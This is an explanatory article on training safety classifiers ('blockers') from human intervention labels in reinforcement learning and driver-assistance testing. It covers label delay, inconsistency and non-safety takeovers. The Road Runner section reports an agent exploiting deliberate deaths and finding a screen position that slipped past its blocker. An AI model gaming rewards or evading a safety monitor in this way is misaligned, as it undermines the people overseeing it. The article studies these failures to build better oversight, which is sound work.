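# Delay, inconsistency and bias in human intervention labels for safety classifiers

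## How a blocker is learned from human interventions

People who test a self-driving car, a robot or a learning program usually have an overseer who watches the system and intervenes, by stopping or overriding it, when it seems about to do harm. For example, a safety driver turns the wheel, or an operator presses the stop button. A record of these interventions provides examples of what one person saw as dangerous. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have used such records to train a *blocker*, a program that decides whether an action proposed by the system may go ahead. A good blocker can replace the overseer, but one trained on late or irrelevant interventions will reproduce them, because the record is its only source of information about danger.

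### States, actions, policies and classifiers

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a family of methods for making a program better at a task by trial and error. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes an agent that acts on an environment. At each moment the environment is in some state *s*. For a car, the state might be the positions and speeds of everything nearby, and for a video game it might be the picture on the screen. The agent picks an action *a* according to its policy, a rule that assigns an action to each state. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the basic learning cycle, in which the agent observes the state, applies an action, then observes the next state and a number called the reward, *R(s, a)*. The agent learns by changing its policy to increase the expected sum of rewards.

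Learning by trial and error is a problem when errors hurt people. An agent without a model of the world to reason with will avoid a harmful action only after trying that action, or a similar one, and receiving a bad reward.

A classifier sorts inputs into classes. It learns to do this from examples that come with the right answer, called the label. A blocker is a classifier with two classes, safe and unsafe. Its input is a state together with a proposed action, and its output is a score *p* between 0 and 1, where a high score means "probably unsafe". Someone must choose a threshold, and the blocker stops every action whose score is above it.

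A missed danger (a false negative) is an unsafe action the blocker lets through, and a needless block (a false positive) is a safe action it stops. Lowering the threshold gives fewer missed dangers and more needless blocks. Both terms also apply to the labels, since an overseer can make the same mistakes.

### The scheme of Saunders and colleagues

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) showed how to replace a watching human with an automatic blocker during reinforcement learning. Goecks (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Methods for Data-Driven and Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describes an earlier proposal by Hilleli and El-Yaniv, who trained a classifier to recognise unsafe states and let it hand control to a safe policy learned from human demonstrations. The 2017 scheme judges the state and the proposed action together, so it can make finer distinctions, such as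 allowing braking but not accelerating ten metres behind a stopped lorry.

At first, a human checks every action before it reaches the environment. At each time step, the human sees the current state *s* and the action *a* that the agent proposes. The human lets acceptable actions through. If an action is catastrophic, the human replaces it with a safe action *a\**, and the agent receives a penalty *r\** instead of the reward it would have earned. Saunders and colleagues call an action catastrophic if the overseer finds it unacceptable under any circumstances, even on the first day of training. For a car learning to drive, hitting a pedestrian is catastrophic, but driving too slowly is not. The overseer's decisions, rather than a written definition, determine which actions count as catastrophic.

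The computer stores each pair (*s*, *a*) with an intervention label, which is either "blocked" or "not blocked". The label is "not blocked" whenever the overseer does nothing, whether because the action was fine or because the overseer was looking elsewhere.

The researchers then pause the environment and train a neural network on the stored pairs. With *y* = 1 for a blocked action and *y* = 0 otherwise, training minimises the average cross-entropy loss

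loss = −[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)].

For a blocked action, a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. Confident disagreement with a label therefore produces a large loss, and the formula doesn't account for the possibility that the label is wrong. If the overseer missed a danger, training pushes the network towards missing it too.

The researchers next choose the blocker's threshold. They want the blocker never to miss a catastrophe, so they can set the threshold very low at first, accept many needless blocks, and raise it only until the agent has enough freedom to learn its task. They check the result against the stored labels, so a blocker that catches every labelled danger may still miss dangers that the overseer let pass.

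The human overseer leaves once the blocker does well on data held back from training. From then on, the blocker checks every action. A high score shows that the blocker agrees with the overseer, who labeled the held-back data with the same habits as the training data.

A blocked action also needs a replacement. Saunders and colleagues avoided training the network to choose one. In two of their games the blocker used a fixed substitution. In the third the agent had to choose again, and one action was always allowed so that the agent could not get stuck.

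### The Atari experiments

The test beds were three Atari video games, which have no real catastrophes, so the researchers stipulated some.

| Game | Stipulated catastrophe | Substitute for a blocked action | Outcome with the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The agent's paddle enters a zone at the bottom of the screen | Move up | No catastrophes |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own defensive barriers | The same action without firing | No catastrophes |
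| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | The agent chooses again | 0.0001 deaths per frame |

A human watched each game for about 4.5 hours, and the blocker then took over for 12 to 24 hours of play at normal speed. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game, and in Road Runner they died 0.005 times per frame, fifty times the rate with the blocker. These results are old and come from small networks (the Pong blocker had two image-processing layers with four filters each), but the procedure and its weaknesses carry over to larger systems.

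The blocker has to stay because penalties alone did not stop the agent from causing catastrophes. Saunders and colleagues tested this with a second agent that received the overseer's penalties while its actions went through unblocked. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty exceeded everything the agent could earn in an episode, so no catastrophe could be worth causing. Catastrophes became rarer but never stopped. At least in Pong, this was because the agent forgot what it had learned. An agent that has learned to avoid an action stops seeing examples of it, its network changes with further training, and it eventually tries the action again. The blocked Pong agent still attempted about 0.012 catastrophes per episode while it was learning. When the researchers switched learning off, the rate fell to 0.003, and it fell to zero when they also removed the randomness from the agent's choices.

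*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found the same persistence in an agent that moved around a small grid world containing lava. Without a shield (a blocker computed from a formal model of the world, with no human labels), the agent reached a reasonable reward but kept committing violations throughout training.

The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained on. It stopped every catastrophe by agents with other architectures and learning algorithms, and even by one that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Training a blocker was harder in Space Invaders because interventions changed the agent's behaviour, and therefore the data the blocker learned from. After a few blocks at the left barrier, the agent stayed at the far left of the screen, where it received no penalties, and the overseer saw hardly any shots at the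 other two barriers. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough examples would take 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent in the centre or on the right.

### What the labels cost in human time

The cost of the labels follows from a short formula:

*C* = *t*<sub>human</sub> × *ρ* × *N*<sub>cat</sub>.

Here *C* is the time the human spends watching, *t*<sub>human</sub> the time needed to judge one observation, *ρ* the number of observations per catastrophic one, and *N*<sub>cat</sub> the number of catastrophic examples the blocker needs. In Pong the human took 0.8 seconds per observation, one observation in 166 was catastrophic, and 120 catastrophes were enough. The product is 15,936 seconds, or about 4.4 hours.

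The ratio *ρ* was low because the untrained agent kept trying to enter the forbidden zone. After 200,000 frames it had mostly stopped, and *ρ* rose to around 100,000. If *ρ* had been that high from the start, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents of the time needed perhaps 100 million frames to reach all the dangerous ledges, so Saunders and colleagues estimated that human oversight would take a year or more.

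Against this stands the saving once the human has left. In a shorter conference version, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2018) set 4 hours spent labelling about 40,000 Space Invaders frames against 125 hours for watching the whole training run of 5 million frames. (At 10,000 frames an hour the full run comes to 500 hours. The lower figure fits if the agent chose an action only on every fourth frame, as in the settings the team listed in 2017.)

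The formula also shows that a blocker may be trained on few examples of danger. With 120 such examples, a dozen wrong labels make up a tenth of the network's evidence of danger.

### The failed Road Runner blocker

In Road Runner the player runs from a coyote and collects points. Learning agents were already known to exploit this game by dying at a precise moment on Level 1, which lets them repeat part of the level and earn more than they would on the harder Level 2. The agent therefore has an incentive to die, and if a blocker stops most deaths, the agent tries variations until one gets through.

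With the first blocker, deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few spikes, but after 16 million frames the death rate climbed to almost the level of an agent with no oversight. Videos showed the agent running along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waiting there for the coyote. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this position looked too different from the training examples for the blocker to recognise it.

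They then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels in the 20,000 frames of training data and retrained the blocker. The death rate fell from one per 500 frames to one per 10,000.

This is a remarkable improvement for 20 minutes of work, and it is good evidence that wrong labels can seriously damage a blocker. It is much weaker evidence about which wrong labels do the damage, because the researchers do not report how many labels they changed, or whether the errors were late presses, overlooked deaths or slips of the finger. They also do not explain how correcting the labels on old frames helped against a trick that supposedly worked because it looked new. One guess is that the wrong labels had made the network worse at recognizing a dangerous coyote, so that it failed whenever the scene was slightly unusual.

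They cleaned the labels by reviewing whole episodes and looking for single frames where the blocker disagreed with the label. This works well for isolated mistakes, because the network has learned the right label from many correctly labelled neighbouring frames, but it works poorly for habitual ones. If the overseer always pressed the button five frames late, the blocker would learn the same delay and agree with the labels. Training methods that tolerate wrong labels aim for a similar gain without a person rereading the frames, and they also have to account for the difference between isolated and habitual errors.

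The team also cleaned the Space Invaders labels this way. Of the two perfect results, only the Pong result had no reported clean-up.

### Why the games were favourable

The researchers slowed the games down while the human overseer was watching, to allow 0.8 seconds for each observation, but traffic can't be slowed to give a driver more time to react. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of how long drivers need to take control, cites 1,143 cases from four vehicle manufacturers, with mean times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. At 45 miles per hour, a car travels about 17 metres in 0.83 seconds and 62 metres in 3.10 seconds.

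The overseers were two of the paper's authors. They had chosen the catastrophes, knew exactly where the forbidden zone began, and had no reason to intervene for anything else. A hired safety driver's decisions to intervene may instead depend on their instructions, their own sense of what is risky, and the need to get through a shift.

The third advantage was that Saunders and colleagues picked only "locally avoidable" catastrophes, which the right action can still avert at the last moment. In Pong, the paddle needs only to move up just before it would enter the zone. An overseer can therefore act very late and still produce a useful label. Losing a point in Pong is different, because the decisive mistake often happens hundreds of frames earlier. Saunders and colleagues note that driving involves both kinds.

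### Blocks, emergency stops and takeovers

The Atari overseer blocked single actions before they took effect. This form of intervention gives the cleanest training labels because each label applies to one proposed action in one state. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists this technique, action filtering, among its recurring themes. It requires a system that shows each action to a person and waits for approval, which few physical machines can do.

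An emergency stop halts the whole machine. The record gives the time of the stop, but someone has to work out which earlier action created the danger. Stopping can also cause harm, since a humanoid robot that freezes mid-stride may fall over. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore trains a separate classifier, with its own threshold, to predict whether the robot can stop safely from its current state, and *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) estimates the probability that a stop will succeed before the robot fails. When a record contains no stop, the overseer may have seen no danger or may have thought stopping was worse than carrying on.

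In a takeover, the overseer takes control for a while. *Learning from Disengagements* (Hans and Adamy, 2025) analysed tests of remotely driven cars in which the safety driver took over by pressing a pedal or moving the steering wheel. From that point the log shows the human's actions, and there is no rejected proposal to label. The moment of takeover is also ambiguous. For *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers from cars with driver assistance and examined those that happened while the car was keeping its lane or following another vehicle. Where the driver braked or steered, that input began before the assistance switched off in 65.6% of cases, typically by less than a tenth of a second.

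Most interventions on real machines are stops or takeovers, and researchers can still train models on them. *LaND* (2020) uses a robot's current observation and a sequence of planned actions to predict the probability that a human will disengage the robot at each future step. However, takeovers are prone to three kinds of error that were largely absent when humans blocked actions in Atari games.

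### Three kinds of label error

Delay is the time between when someone could first have recognised the danger and when the intervention is recorded. In an extreme case, an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the driving system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact, but the operator, who had been looking down towards her phone, began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact. A log with ten entries per second would hold about 55 "did not intervene" labels from that interval. The NTSB found that by 1.2 seconds before impact, the situation had exceeded what the system's braking was designed to handle, so the one "intervened" label would come after the point of no return, the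 last moment at which some available action still prevents the harm. A blocker trained on such labels would learn that the approach was safe and would miss the danger while blocking could still help.

Inconsistency means that similar situations receive different labels, because overseers differ or because one overseer changes over time. For example, when two drivers with the same assistance system approach the same slow car, one might brake early while the other lets the system handle it. *Human-Machine Interaction in Automated Vehicles* (2024) models such drivers as accumulating evidence against the automation until it reaches a personal threshold, with distrustful drivers starting closer to theirs. Research cited in *Do you trust me?* also links higher trust to later takeovers or none. In the 2024 model, the evidence is the difference between the automation's driving and the driver's own,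 so a driver can reach the threshold when there is no danger, because the car drives in an unfamiliar way. A blocker trained on both drivers gets contradictory labels for the same approach and will tend towards a score in between, which depends on how many hours each of them drove.

The remaining error comes from interventions made for reasons other than safety. Of the 16,446 takeovers that Wang and Zhou collected, 4,192 were turns, 2,581 were lane changes and 3,090 were stops for red lights, stop signs and the like, together 60% of the total. A driver who takes the wheel to turn into a side street has not judged the car's behaviour unsafe. If the label records only that the driver intervened, a blocker will learn to block needlessly at side streets. The stops are harder to classify. They were routine for the driver, but Wang and Zhou describe them as beyond the assistance system's capabilities,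 and a car that drove through a red light would have been dangerous.

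## Recording takeovers and separating safety from other reasons

A log may use "intervened" both for a driver who brakes for a stopped lorry and for one who takes over to leave at the next exit. A blocker should learn only from the first kind of intervention. Separating the two later depends on what the machine recorded at the time, so engineers have to decide what to log before the first drive.

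### What to log

The following entries would let someone interpret an intervention months afterwards.

| Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|
| The state, including several seconds before the intervention | Shows whether the overseer reacted to one action or to something that built up |
| The action the system proposed and the action the machine carried out | The label belongs to the proposal, and during a takeover the two differ |
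| The first human input and the switch of control, as separate times | Keeps the human's braking or steering apart from the system's |
| The cause of the switch (pedal, wheel, button or the system itself) | Keeps the system's own shutdowns out of the intervention labels |
| The software version | Makes it possible to rerun the situation without the human |
| A code for the overseer, with their training and instructions | Allows comparison between overseers |
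| Time on shift | Allows comparison between early and late hours |
| Where the overseer was looking | Separates approval from inattention when nobody intervenes |
| The reason for the intervention | Separates safety from everything else |

When a driver takes over, the action the system proposed is easily lost from the record. The system stops steering, but its software can go on calculating what it would have done, and the log should record the result. If the log holds only the human's actions, a carelessly written training program will label as "unsafe" the braking that prevented an accident.

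The two times matter for a similar reason. In most of the takeovers with braking or steering that Wang and Zhou examined, the driver acted before the assistance switched off, with a median lead of 0.08 seconds. That is less than one entry in a log with ten entries per second, but up to eight in their dataset, ADAS-TO (ADAS stands for advanced driver-assistance systems), which has signals at up to 100 entries per second. Those entries still count as driving by the assistance, although the driver is already braking or steering. A blocker trained on them could learn to recognize danger by the driver's input, and would then miss the danger when no human is there to intervene. Cutting off the training state at the first human input avoids this.

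Finding the first input takes care. Wang and Zhou counted steering only when the car detected the driver's hand and the wheel turned faster than 2 degrees per second. They excluded the accelerator because pressing it switches the assistance off in some cars but only overrides it briefly in others. A driver can also cancel with a button, which doesn't show up in pedal or steering data. Of 308 takeovers they examined in more detail, 209 began with the brake, and 12 had no recorded pedal or steering input from ten seconds before the assistance switched off to two seconds after. In some of those 12, the system may have shut itself down.

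Eye tracking helps mostly with the moments when nobody intervenes. If it shows that the overseer was looking at a phone, a training program can discard the label "did not intervene". Eye tracking is feasible in ordinary traffic. *A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* uses records of where drivers looked around the time they switched off Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and keeps its distance on highways. The records cover 290 such occasions, all in non-critical situations.

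The overseer can give a reason immediately, by voice or with one of a few buttons, or later while watching a replay. An immediate answer will be crude because someone who has just grabbed the wheel is busy. A replay gives the overseer time to think, but by then they know how the situation ended, and a sensible takeover can look unnecessary because nothing happened. It seems best to collect both answers and record when each was given. The list of reasons also needs a "don't know" option. Nordhoff (2024), in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, interviewed 103 users of Tesla's driver assistance, some of whom described switching it off without knowing why.

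### How Wang and Zhou sorted 16,446 takeovers

The ADAS-TO takeovers come from 364 drivers on 2,585 drives in 99 car models. The drivers were on ordinary trips and had neither the training nor the instructions of a safety driver. The research team contributed some of the drives, from around Tampa, Florida, and volunteers contributed the others. All the cars carried equipment based on openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance program. In about a third of the clips openpilot drove the car, and in the others it only recorded while the manufacturer's system drove. A program searched the logs for switches from assisted to manual driving, discarded changes that lasted less than a second, and cut a 20-second clip centered on each remaining switch.

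Rules first flagged probable turns, lane changes and stops from the steering, path curvature, turn signals and speed. Reviewers then watched each clip's 20 seconds of video alongside the recorded signals and decided whether it showed a planned manoeuvre. They did not count a turn signal alone as a lane change. They kept clips of gentle bends, small steering corrections and slow driving behind another car, and removed those of roundabouts, lane shifts at roadworks and humps in the road. They also set aside 254 clips as unusual or unclear. Removing these and the planned manoeuvres left 6,329 clips, and the final set has 6,206, or 38% of the total.

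To see how reliable the categories were, the team relabelled 325 clips without looking at the earlier labels. The two rounds agreed on 79.4%. Some of that agreement would arise by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for it:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Here it was 0.53, which implies chance agreement of about 56%. So even with video, signals and unlimited time, people in one research team put about one clip in five into a different category the second time. The team did not record who reviewed which clip, so nobody can now find out whether one reviewer accounts for most of the disagreement. The advice to log the overseer's identity also applies to the people who sort the log.

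The larger problem for a blocker is that Wang and Zhou sorted the clips by manoeuvre, which suited their study of how people brake behind other cars but is only a rough guide to safety. Their 6,206 takeovers include some by drivers who felt the car was following too closely for comfort, or who preferred to drive. The clips they removed include stops at red lights and stop signs, where the assistance might have driven straight on. Someone building a blocker from ADAS-TO would have to revisit these clips and decide whether the blocker should handle traffic lights.

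It is also unclear how well the proportions apply to professional testing. A self-driving car under test usually makes its own turns and follows a route set in advance, so its safety driver has much less reason to take over at a junction. The share of planned manoeuvres should be far lower in such testing.

### Looking for danger in the recorded motion

It would be faster to recognise dangerous takeovers from speed, distance and braking than to watch thousands of clips. Wang and Zhou did something like this in a separate review. They started with 5,781 takeovers at more than 3 metres per second and selected those that met at least one of nine indicators, such as braking harder than 5 metres per second squared, a position more than 0.85 metres from the middle of the lane, or a time to collision below 2 seconds. (The time to collision is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at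 which the gap is closing.) They then labelled the context of 749 such cases by hand.

In 323 of the cases, or 43%, the car was rapidly closing on a vehicle ahead. In 16% there was a sharp curve, in 14% a large or very close vehicle alongside, and in 11% another vehicle that suddenly cut in. One case could have several labels.

In 97 of the 323 rapid approaches, the video showed a vehicle ahead that was missing from the logged signals, appeared in them late or did not match them. When the overseer brakes for a car that is missing from the log, a blocker trained on the signals alone learns that an empty road is unsafe. Keeping the raw video is the only protection against this.

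One weakness of using this selection as a source of labels is that eight of the nine indicators cover only the seconds after the switch of control, when the human was driving. A driver who brakes hard for a motorway exit may well meet one of them, while a driver who sees trouble early and slows down gently meets none, even though that second takeover would make an excellent training example.

Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, give an idea of how often that happens. They grouped 214 takeovers from eight drivers using Cadillac's Super Cruise and 525 from eight drivers using Tesla's Autopilot by how the car moved in the following ten seconds. In about two thirds of the takeovers in each car, it was travelling at a little over 60 miles per hour and hardly changed speed or direction. In the next largest group, with 52 Super Cruise takeovers and 119 Autopilot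 takeovers, the driver braked after taking over. The Super Cruise drivers braked hard, reaching 4.85 metres per second squared, close to the limit that Wang and Zhou used for a safety-critical case. But after 42% of these Super Cruise takeovers, and 50% of those in the corresponding Autopilot group, the driver left the highway within a minute. With Super Cruise, the exit came 14.5 seconds after the takeover on average. Many of these drivers were probably slowing down for the ramp.

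A more refined approach is to compare the car with a human driver. Wang and Zhou fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which the driver kept following the same vehicle after taking over. The model works with looming, the closing speed *c* divided by the gap *s*:

*Λ* = *c* / *s*.

If a car is 30 metres behind another and approaches it at 3 metres per second, the looming is 0.1 per second. For each moment before a takeover, they put the simulated human in the car's position one second earlier, let the vehicle ahead move as recorded, and calculated the looming that the human would have reached. The excess looming is

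*D* = max(0, *Λ*<sub>car</sub> − *Λ*<sub>human</sub>),

and it is large when the assistance has braked less than a person would. Across 1,887 approaches, of which 308 ended in a takeover within three seconds, each additional 0.01 per second of excess looming went with about 20% higher odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second.

This is decent evidence that drivers who take over while following another car often do so because the car is braking too little. But the excess is a weak tool for sorting individual takeovers. A statistical model that already included speed and ordinary looming ranked a moment just before a takeover above another moment 75.6% of the time, and adding the excess raised this to 76.5%. Much of what makes a driver take over does not show up in the motion of the two vehicles.

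### The reasons drivers give

Nordhoff's interviews help to fill this gap. She sorted the reasons for switching off Autopilot or FSD Beta, its extension for city streets, into 35 categories and counted the mentions of each. The right-hand column below gives a rough judgement of whether a blocker should learn from each kind of takeover.

| Reason | Mentions | Relevant to a blocker? |
|---|---|---|
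| Turns of various kinds | 186 | Sometimes |
| Objects and events, such as potholes, parked cars and emergency vehicles | 149 | Usually |
| The driver expects the automation to fail | 138 | Usually |
| New software, its bugs and tests of its limits | 35 | Seldom |
| A passenger feels uncomfortable | 28 | Seldom |
| Sudden hard braking by the car | 25 | Sometimes |
| Enjoyment of driving | 17 | No |
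| Wrong route | 15 | No |
| Hurry, a very short trip, or parking at the end | 14 | No |
| Accidental force on the steering wheel | 10 | No |
| Embarrassment in front of other road users | 2 | No |

These numbers are rough because a program counted how often a word for the reason appeared within ten words of a word for disengagement. They measure what people talked about in interviews and are little evidence of how often people take over on the road. The counts also miss a good deal. Embarrassment scored only two, although a category needed at least five respondents to be included. Nordhoff recruited through online Tesla communities, and 91% of the respondents were men, many of them engineers, who are perhaps more inclined than others to test new software at its limits.

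Still, the list is useful for designing the reason field in a log, and it shows that some reasons are hard to classify. For example, a driver who expects the automation to fail takes over before it has done anything wrong. That takeover might be the ideal early label, or the system might have coped well without it. Nordhoff's description of this category includes discomfort and lack of trust as well as the wish to avoid a collision.

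Drivers also intervene by accident. *Modeling Driver-Automation Interaction using A Naturalistic Multimodal Driving Dataset* (2022) covered about 97 hours of driving by two Autopilot users and found that even small steering movements and changes of speed led to disengagements. Some users told Nordhoff that the automation had switched itself off because they were not watching the road. Such a disengagement reflects the driver's inattention and should never be used as a label for the car's driving.

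Time pressure makes it even harder to tell why someone took over. Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, had people in a driving simulator respond to a system's suggestions about routes, overtaking and avoiding collisions. With more than 3.5 seconds to decide, participants made choices close to the best ones, as measured by people's own ratings of gains and losses. With less time, they made simple, cautious choices, such as always avoiding the other car, whatever the system suggested. A hurried takeover may therefore reflect the lack of time more than the danger, so the log should show how much time the overseer had.

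### Robot operators and stalled progress

Robot arms have no motorway exits, but their operators too step in for reasons other than danger. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied eight people who were familiar with controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated arm while it learned three tasks, such as lifting an object or moving a can, and could take over at any time with a three-dimensional mouse. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 recorded steps. (The team went on to train robots on such corrections, with a method that treats them as hints for exploration.)

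The researchers wanted to know whether people react to a single bad action or to a lack of progress. To measure both, they first trained an expert policy for each task and a value function, *V\**(*s*), which is higher when the expert would need fewer steps to finish from state *s*. A second function, *Q\**(*s*, *a*), gives the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then continuing as the expert would.

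If people reacted to single bad actions, the robot's action should have compared worse with the expert's at the moments of takeover than at other times. The ratio of the two values was in fact nearly the same. Progress over the last *k* steps,

*V\**(*s*<sub>t</sub>) − *V\**(*s*<sub>t−k</sub>),

separated the two much better. It was lower before takeovers than elsewhere, for all eight participants. People typically stepped in after the arm had stopped getting closer to its goal or had begun to move away from it.

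The researchers also tested how well each idea predicts takeovers in data they held back. Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of takeovers that were predicted.

| Rule for predicting a takeover | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random, at the rate of the human participants | 8.4% | 8.4% |
| The robot's current action is poor | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Recent progress is below a threshold | 17.5% | 60.6% |

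Stalled progress is clearly the better predictor, but more than four out of five of its predictions were wrong. The result is also unsurprising, because the participants had agreed to step in when the robot seemed unsuccessful or made too little progress, and nothing in the three tasks could hurt anyone. With different instructions, or with someone's hand near the gripper, they might well have reacted to single actions. The study is good evidence that interventions logged during robot training mostly reflect the robot's performance, but it doesn't show much about how people respond to danger.

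The finding is still a problem for blockers, because the ones described so far take only the current state and proposed action as input. If the overseer stepped in because the arm had been fumbling for ten seconds, the same state and action will be labeled "intervened" after a long fumble and "did not intervene" after a short one, and the blocker cannot distinguish the two cases. Either it needs the recent history as an input, or someone has to remove these interventions before training.

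A takeover also doesn't prove that the robot's action was worse than the human's. Depending on the participant, the human's action had the higher *Q\** in only 52% to 70% of corrections, and 30% of the takeovers left the arm further from its goal than before. Some of this may be due to the clumsy mouse, but when an overseer takes control in order to help, the takeover is poor evidence of the quality of the action it replaced.

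### Official counts of disengagements

Interventions by trained safety drivers are on public record because California's testing rules required companies to report them each year. The first seven companies, including Google, filed their reports on 1 January 2016. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars*, a disengagement in these reports means that the safety driver had to take control quickly because hardware or software had failed or the driver suspected a problem. Nine companies reported 2,578 disengagements for 2016.

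Waymo, the successor to Google's project, drove 635,868 miles that year, over 95% of all the miles, and reported 124 disengagements, or about one every 5,100 miles. The other eight companies together reported 2,454 on fewer than 33,500 miles, at least one every 14 miles. Better software surely explains part of the difference. Easier roads, safety drivers who were slower to step in, or a narrower view of what had to be reported may also explain part of it, but these causes can't be separated using the totals. The totals also can't be used to train a blocker, because they include neither the state nor the action, but the reports did establish the habit of writing down a cause for each event.

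### Replaying the moment without the human

Engineers who have the system's software can check more directly whether an intervention prevented harm. They can use counterfactual replay, which simulates what the system would have done in the recorded situation if the human had not intervened. If the simulated car hits something, the takeover was necessary.

Waymo applied the method to more than 6.1 million miles of driving around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all of it in 2019 with a trained operator behind the wheel. InfoQ's *Waymo Publishes Autonomous Vehicle Safety Report* (2020) reports 18 actual collisions and 29 simulated ones that would probably have happened if the operator had not taken over. Training a blocker on only the actual collisions would discard more than 60% of these 47 events. The simulated collisions are also unusually good labels, because each comes with an explanation of what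 the human prevented.

First, the car's software receives the recorded scene and continues driving from the moment the human took over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020), Waymo's account of the method, explains that the company used its 2019 software, although newer versions existed. Engineers had used the same disengagements to improve the newer software, so it would have looked better than it was in this test. Replaying the scenes with the newer software is still useful for finding out which old dangers remain.

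In many cases the simulated car stays well clear of everyone, and the replay can stop there. If it comes close to another road user, the recording is no longer reliable, because that person was reacting to a car that a human had already slowed down. The engineers then have to simulate that person too, and the answer depends partly on the assumptions they make.

The label a takeover gets from a replay can depend on small assumptions about how other drivers react. Suppose a safety driver brakes because a van seems about to run a stop sign. In the replay, the test car drives on and blocks the junction while the van is still 35 metres away, travelling at 15 metres per second. If the simulated van driver reacts after one second and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, the van covers 15 metres before the brakes act and 15² / (2 × 6) ≈ 19 metres while braking. It stops after 34 metres, just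 short of the car, and the takeover gets the label "needless". If the driver takes half a second longer to react, the van needs 41 metres and hits the car, so the takeover gets the label "necessary".

This matters especially for Waymo's figures. According to the Daily Herald's *Waymo seeks to calm doubts about driverless cars with data trove*, all 29 simulated collisions involved aberrant behaviour by others, such as missed stop signs and failures to yield. A model of how people normally drive is probably least reliable for someone who has just ignored a stop sign. The article also reports that the safety drivers anticipated these dangers better than the software did. Their takeovers are therefore valuable to a blocker even though the test car was not at fault, because a blocker has to prevent the collision whoever causes it.

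A replay without a collision is weaker evidence, because the car may have missed a cyclist by 20 centimetres, and most people would want a blocker to prevent that too. Storing the smallest simulated distance, or the range of outcomes under several assumptions about the other road users, is better than storing only whether the car collided.

Many logs do not allow a replay. About two thirds of the ADAS-TO clips come from manufacturers' own systems, whose software outsiders cannot rerun, and Wang and Zhou state that their data do not establish what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. For such logs, the only remaining evidence is the overseer's stated reason and a careful reviewer's judgment.

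### What an unsorted log teaches

If interventions are not sorted by reason and all count as signs of danger, a blocker trained on robot operators' interventions would learn to stop hesitation. An arm that pauses to line up a peg with a hole looks much like an arm that is stuck, so both would get high scores. Blocking can also prolong a stall. If the arm stands still whenever an action is blocked, it makes no progress, its score stays high, and the blocker keeps blocking.

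A blocker trained on drivers' takeovers would become biased against unusual routes. People take the wheel when the navigation sends them the wrong way or when they want to leave the highway early, so the blocker would rate staying in lane before a popular exit as unsafe. It would also learn from takeovers prompted by discomfort, such as those by Nordhoff's respondents when the car braked hard for no visible reason. Such braking can be dangerous if someone is close behind, but a blocker that learns to treat hard braking as unsafe may prevent it when a child runs into the road.

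Even a well-chosen threshold is unlikely to filter out these weaker lessons, because training fits the score to how often overseers intervene, whatever their reasons. If overseers intervene in a fraction *q* of similar situations, the cross-entropy loss averaged over those situations is smallest when the score *p* equals *q*.

If the driver takes over to leave the highway on 40 of 100 approaches to an exit, and brakes before the system does on 30 of 100 approaches to a stopped lorry, the blocker will score the exit 0.40 and the lorry 0.30. Any threshold low enough to stop the car before the lorry will also stop it at the exit.

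Someone could sort the takeovers and discard those that had nothing to do with safety. Suppose the sorter gets one in five wrong, about the rate at which Wang and Zhou's two rounds of labels disagreed. At the exit, 8 of the 40 takeovers wrongly remain alongside 60 uneventful approaches, so the score falls to 8/68, or 0.12. At the lorry, the sorter wrongly discards 6 of the 30 takeovers, and the score falls only to 24/94, or 0.26. With a threshold of 0.2, the blocker stops the car before the lorry and lets it drive past the exit.

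## Measuring how late the labels are

An overseer who intervenes only for safety can still produce a bad label by intervening too late. The acceptable delay depends on the situation, so we start with a case simple enough to calculate.

### The point of no return as a test

A car drives at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stopped obstacle. A bend hides the obstacle until the car is 60 metres away, so nobody could recognise the danger earlier. The brakes decelerate the car at *a* = 6 metres per second squared. The braking distance from speed *v* is *v*²/(2*a*), which is 33.3 metres for this car. A blocker also needs time to process the sensor data and send a command to the brakes. If that takes 0.2 seconds, the car travels another 4 metres, so the blocker's point of no return is 37.3 metres before the obstacle.

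The car gets there 1.13 seconds after the obstacle comes into view. For a hazard that becomes recognisable at distance *D* and a blocker with lag *L*, the longest label delay that still gives a useful label is

*T* = *D*/*v* − *v*/(2*a*) − *L*.

An intervention after 0.9 seconds puts the label at 42 metres, where a blocker could still stop the car, but one after 1.3 seconds puts it at 34 metres, which is too close to stop. Testing whether a label came too late requires only the speed and the gap at the intervention, so engineers can apply the test to a log even if they don't know when the hazard first became visible.

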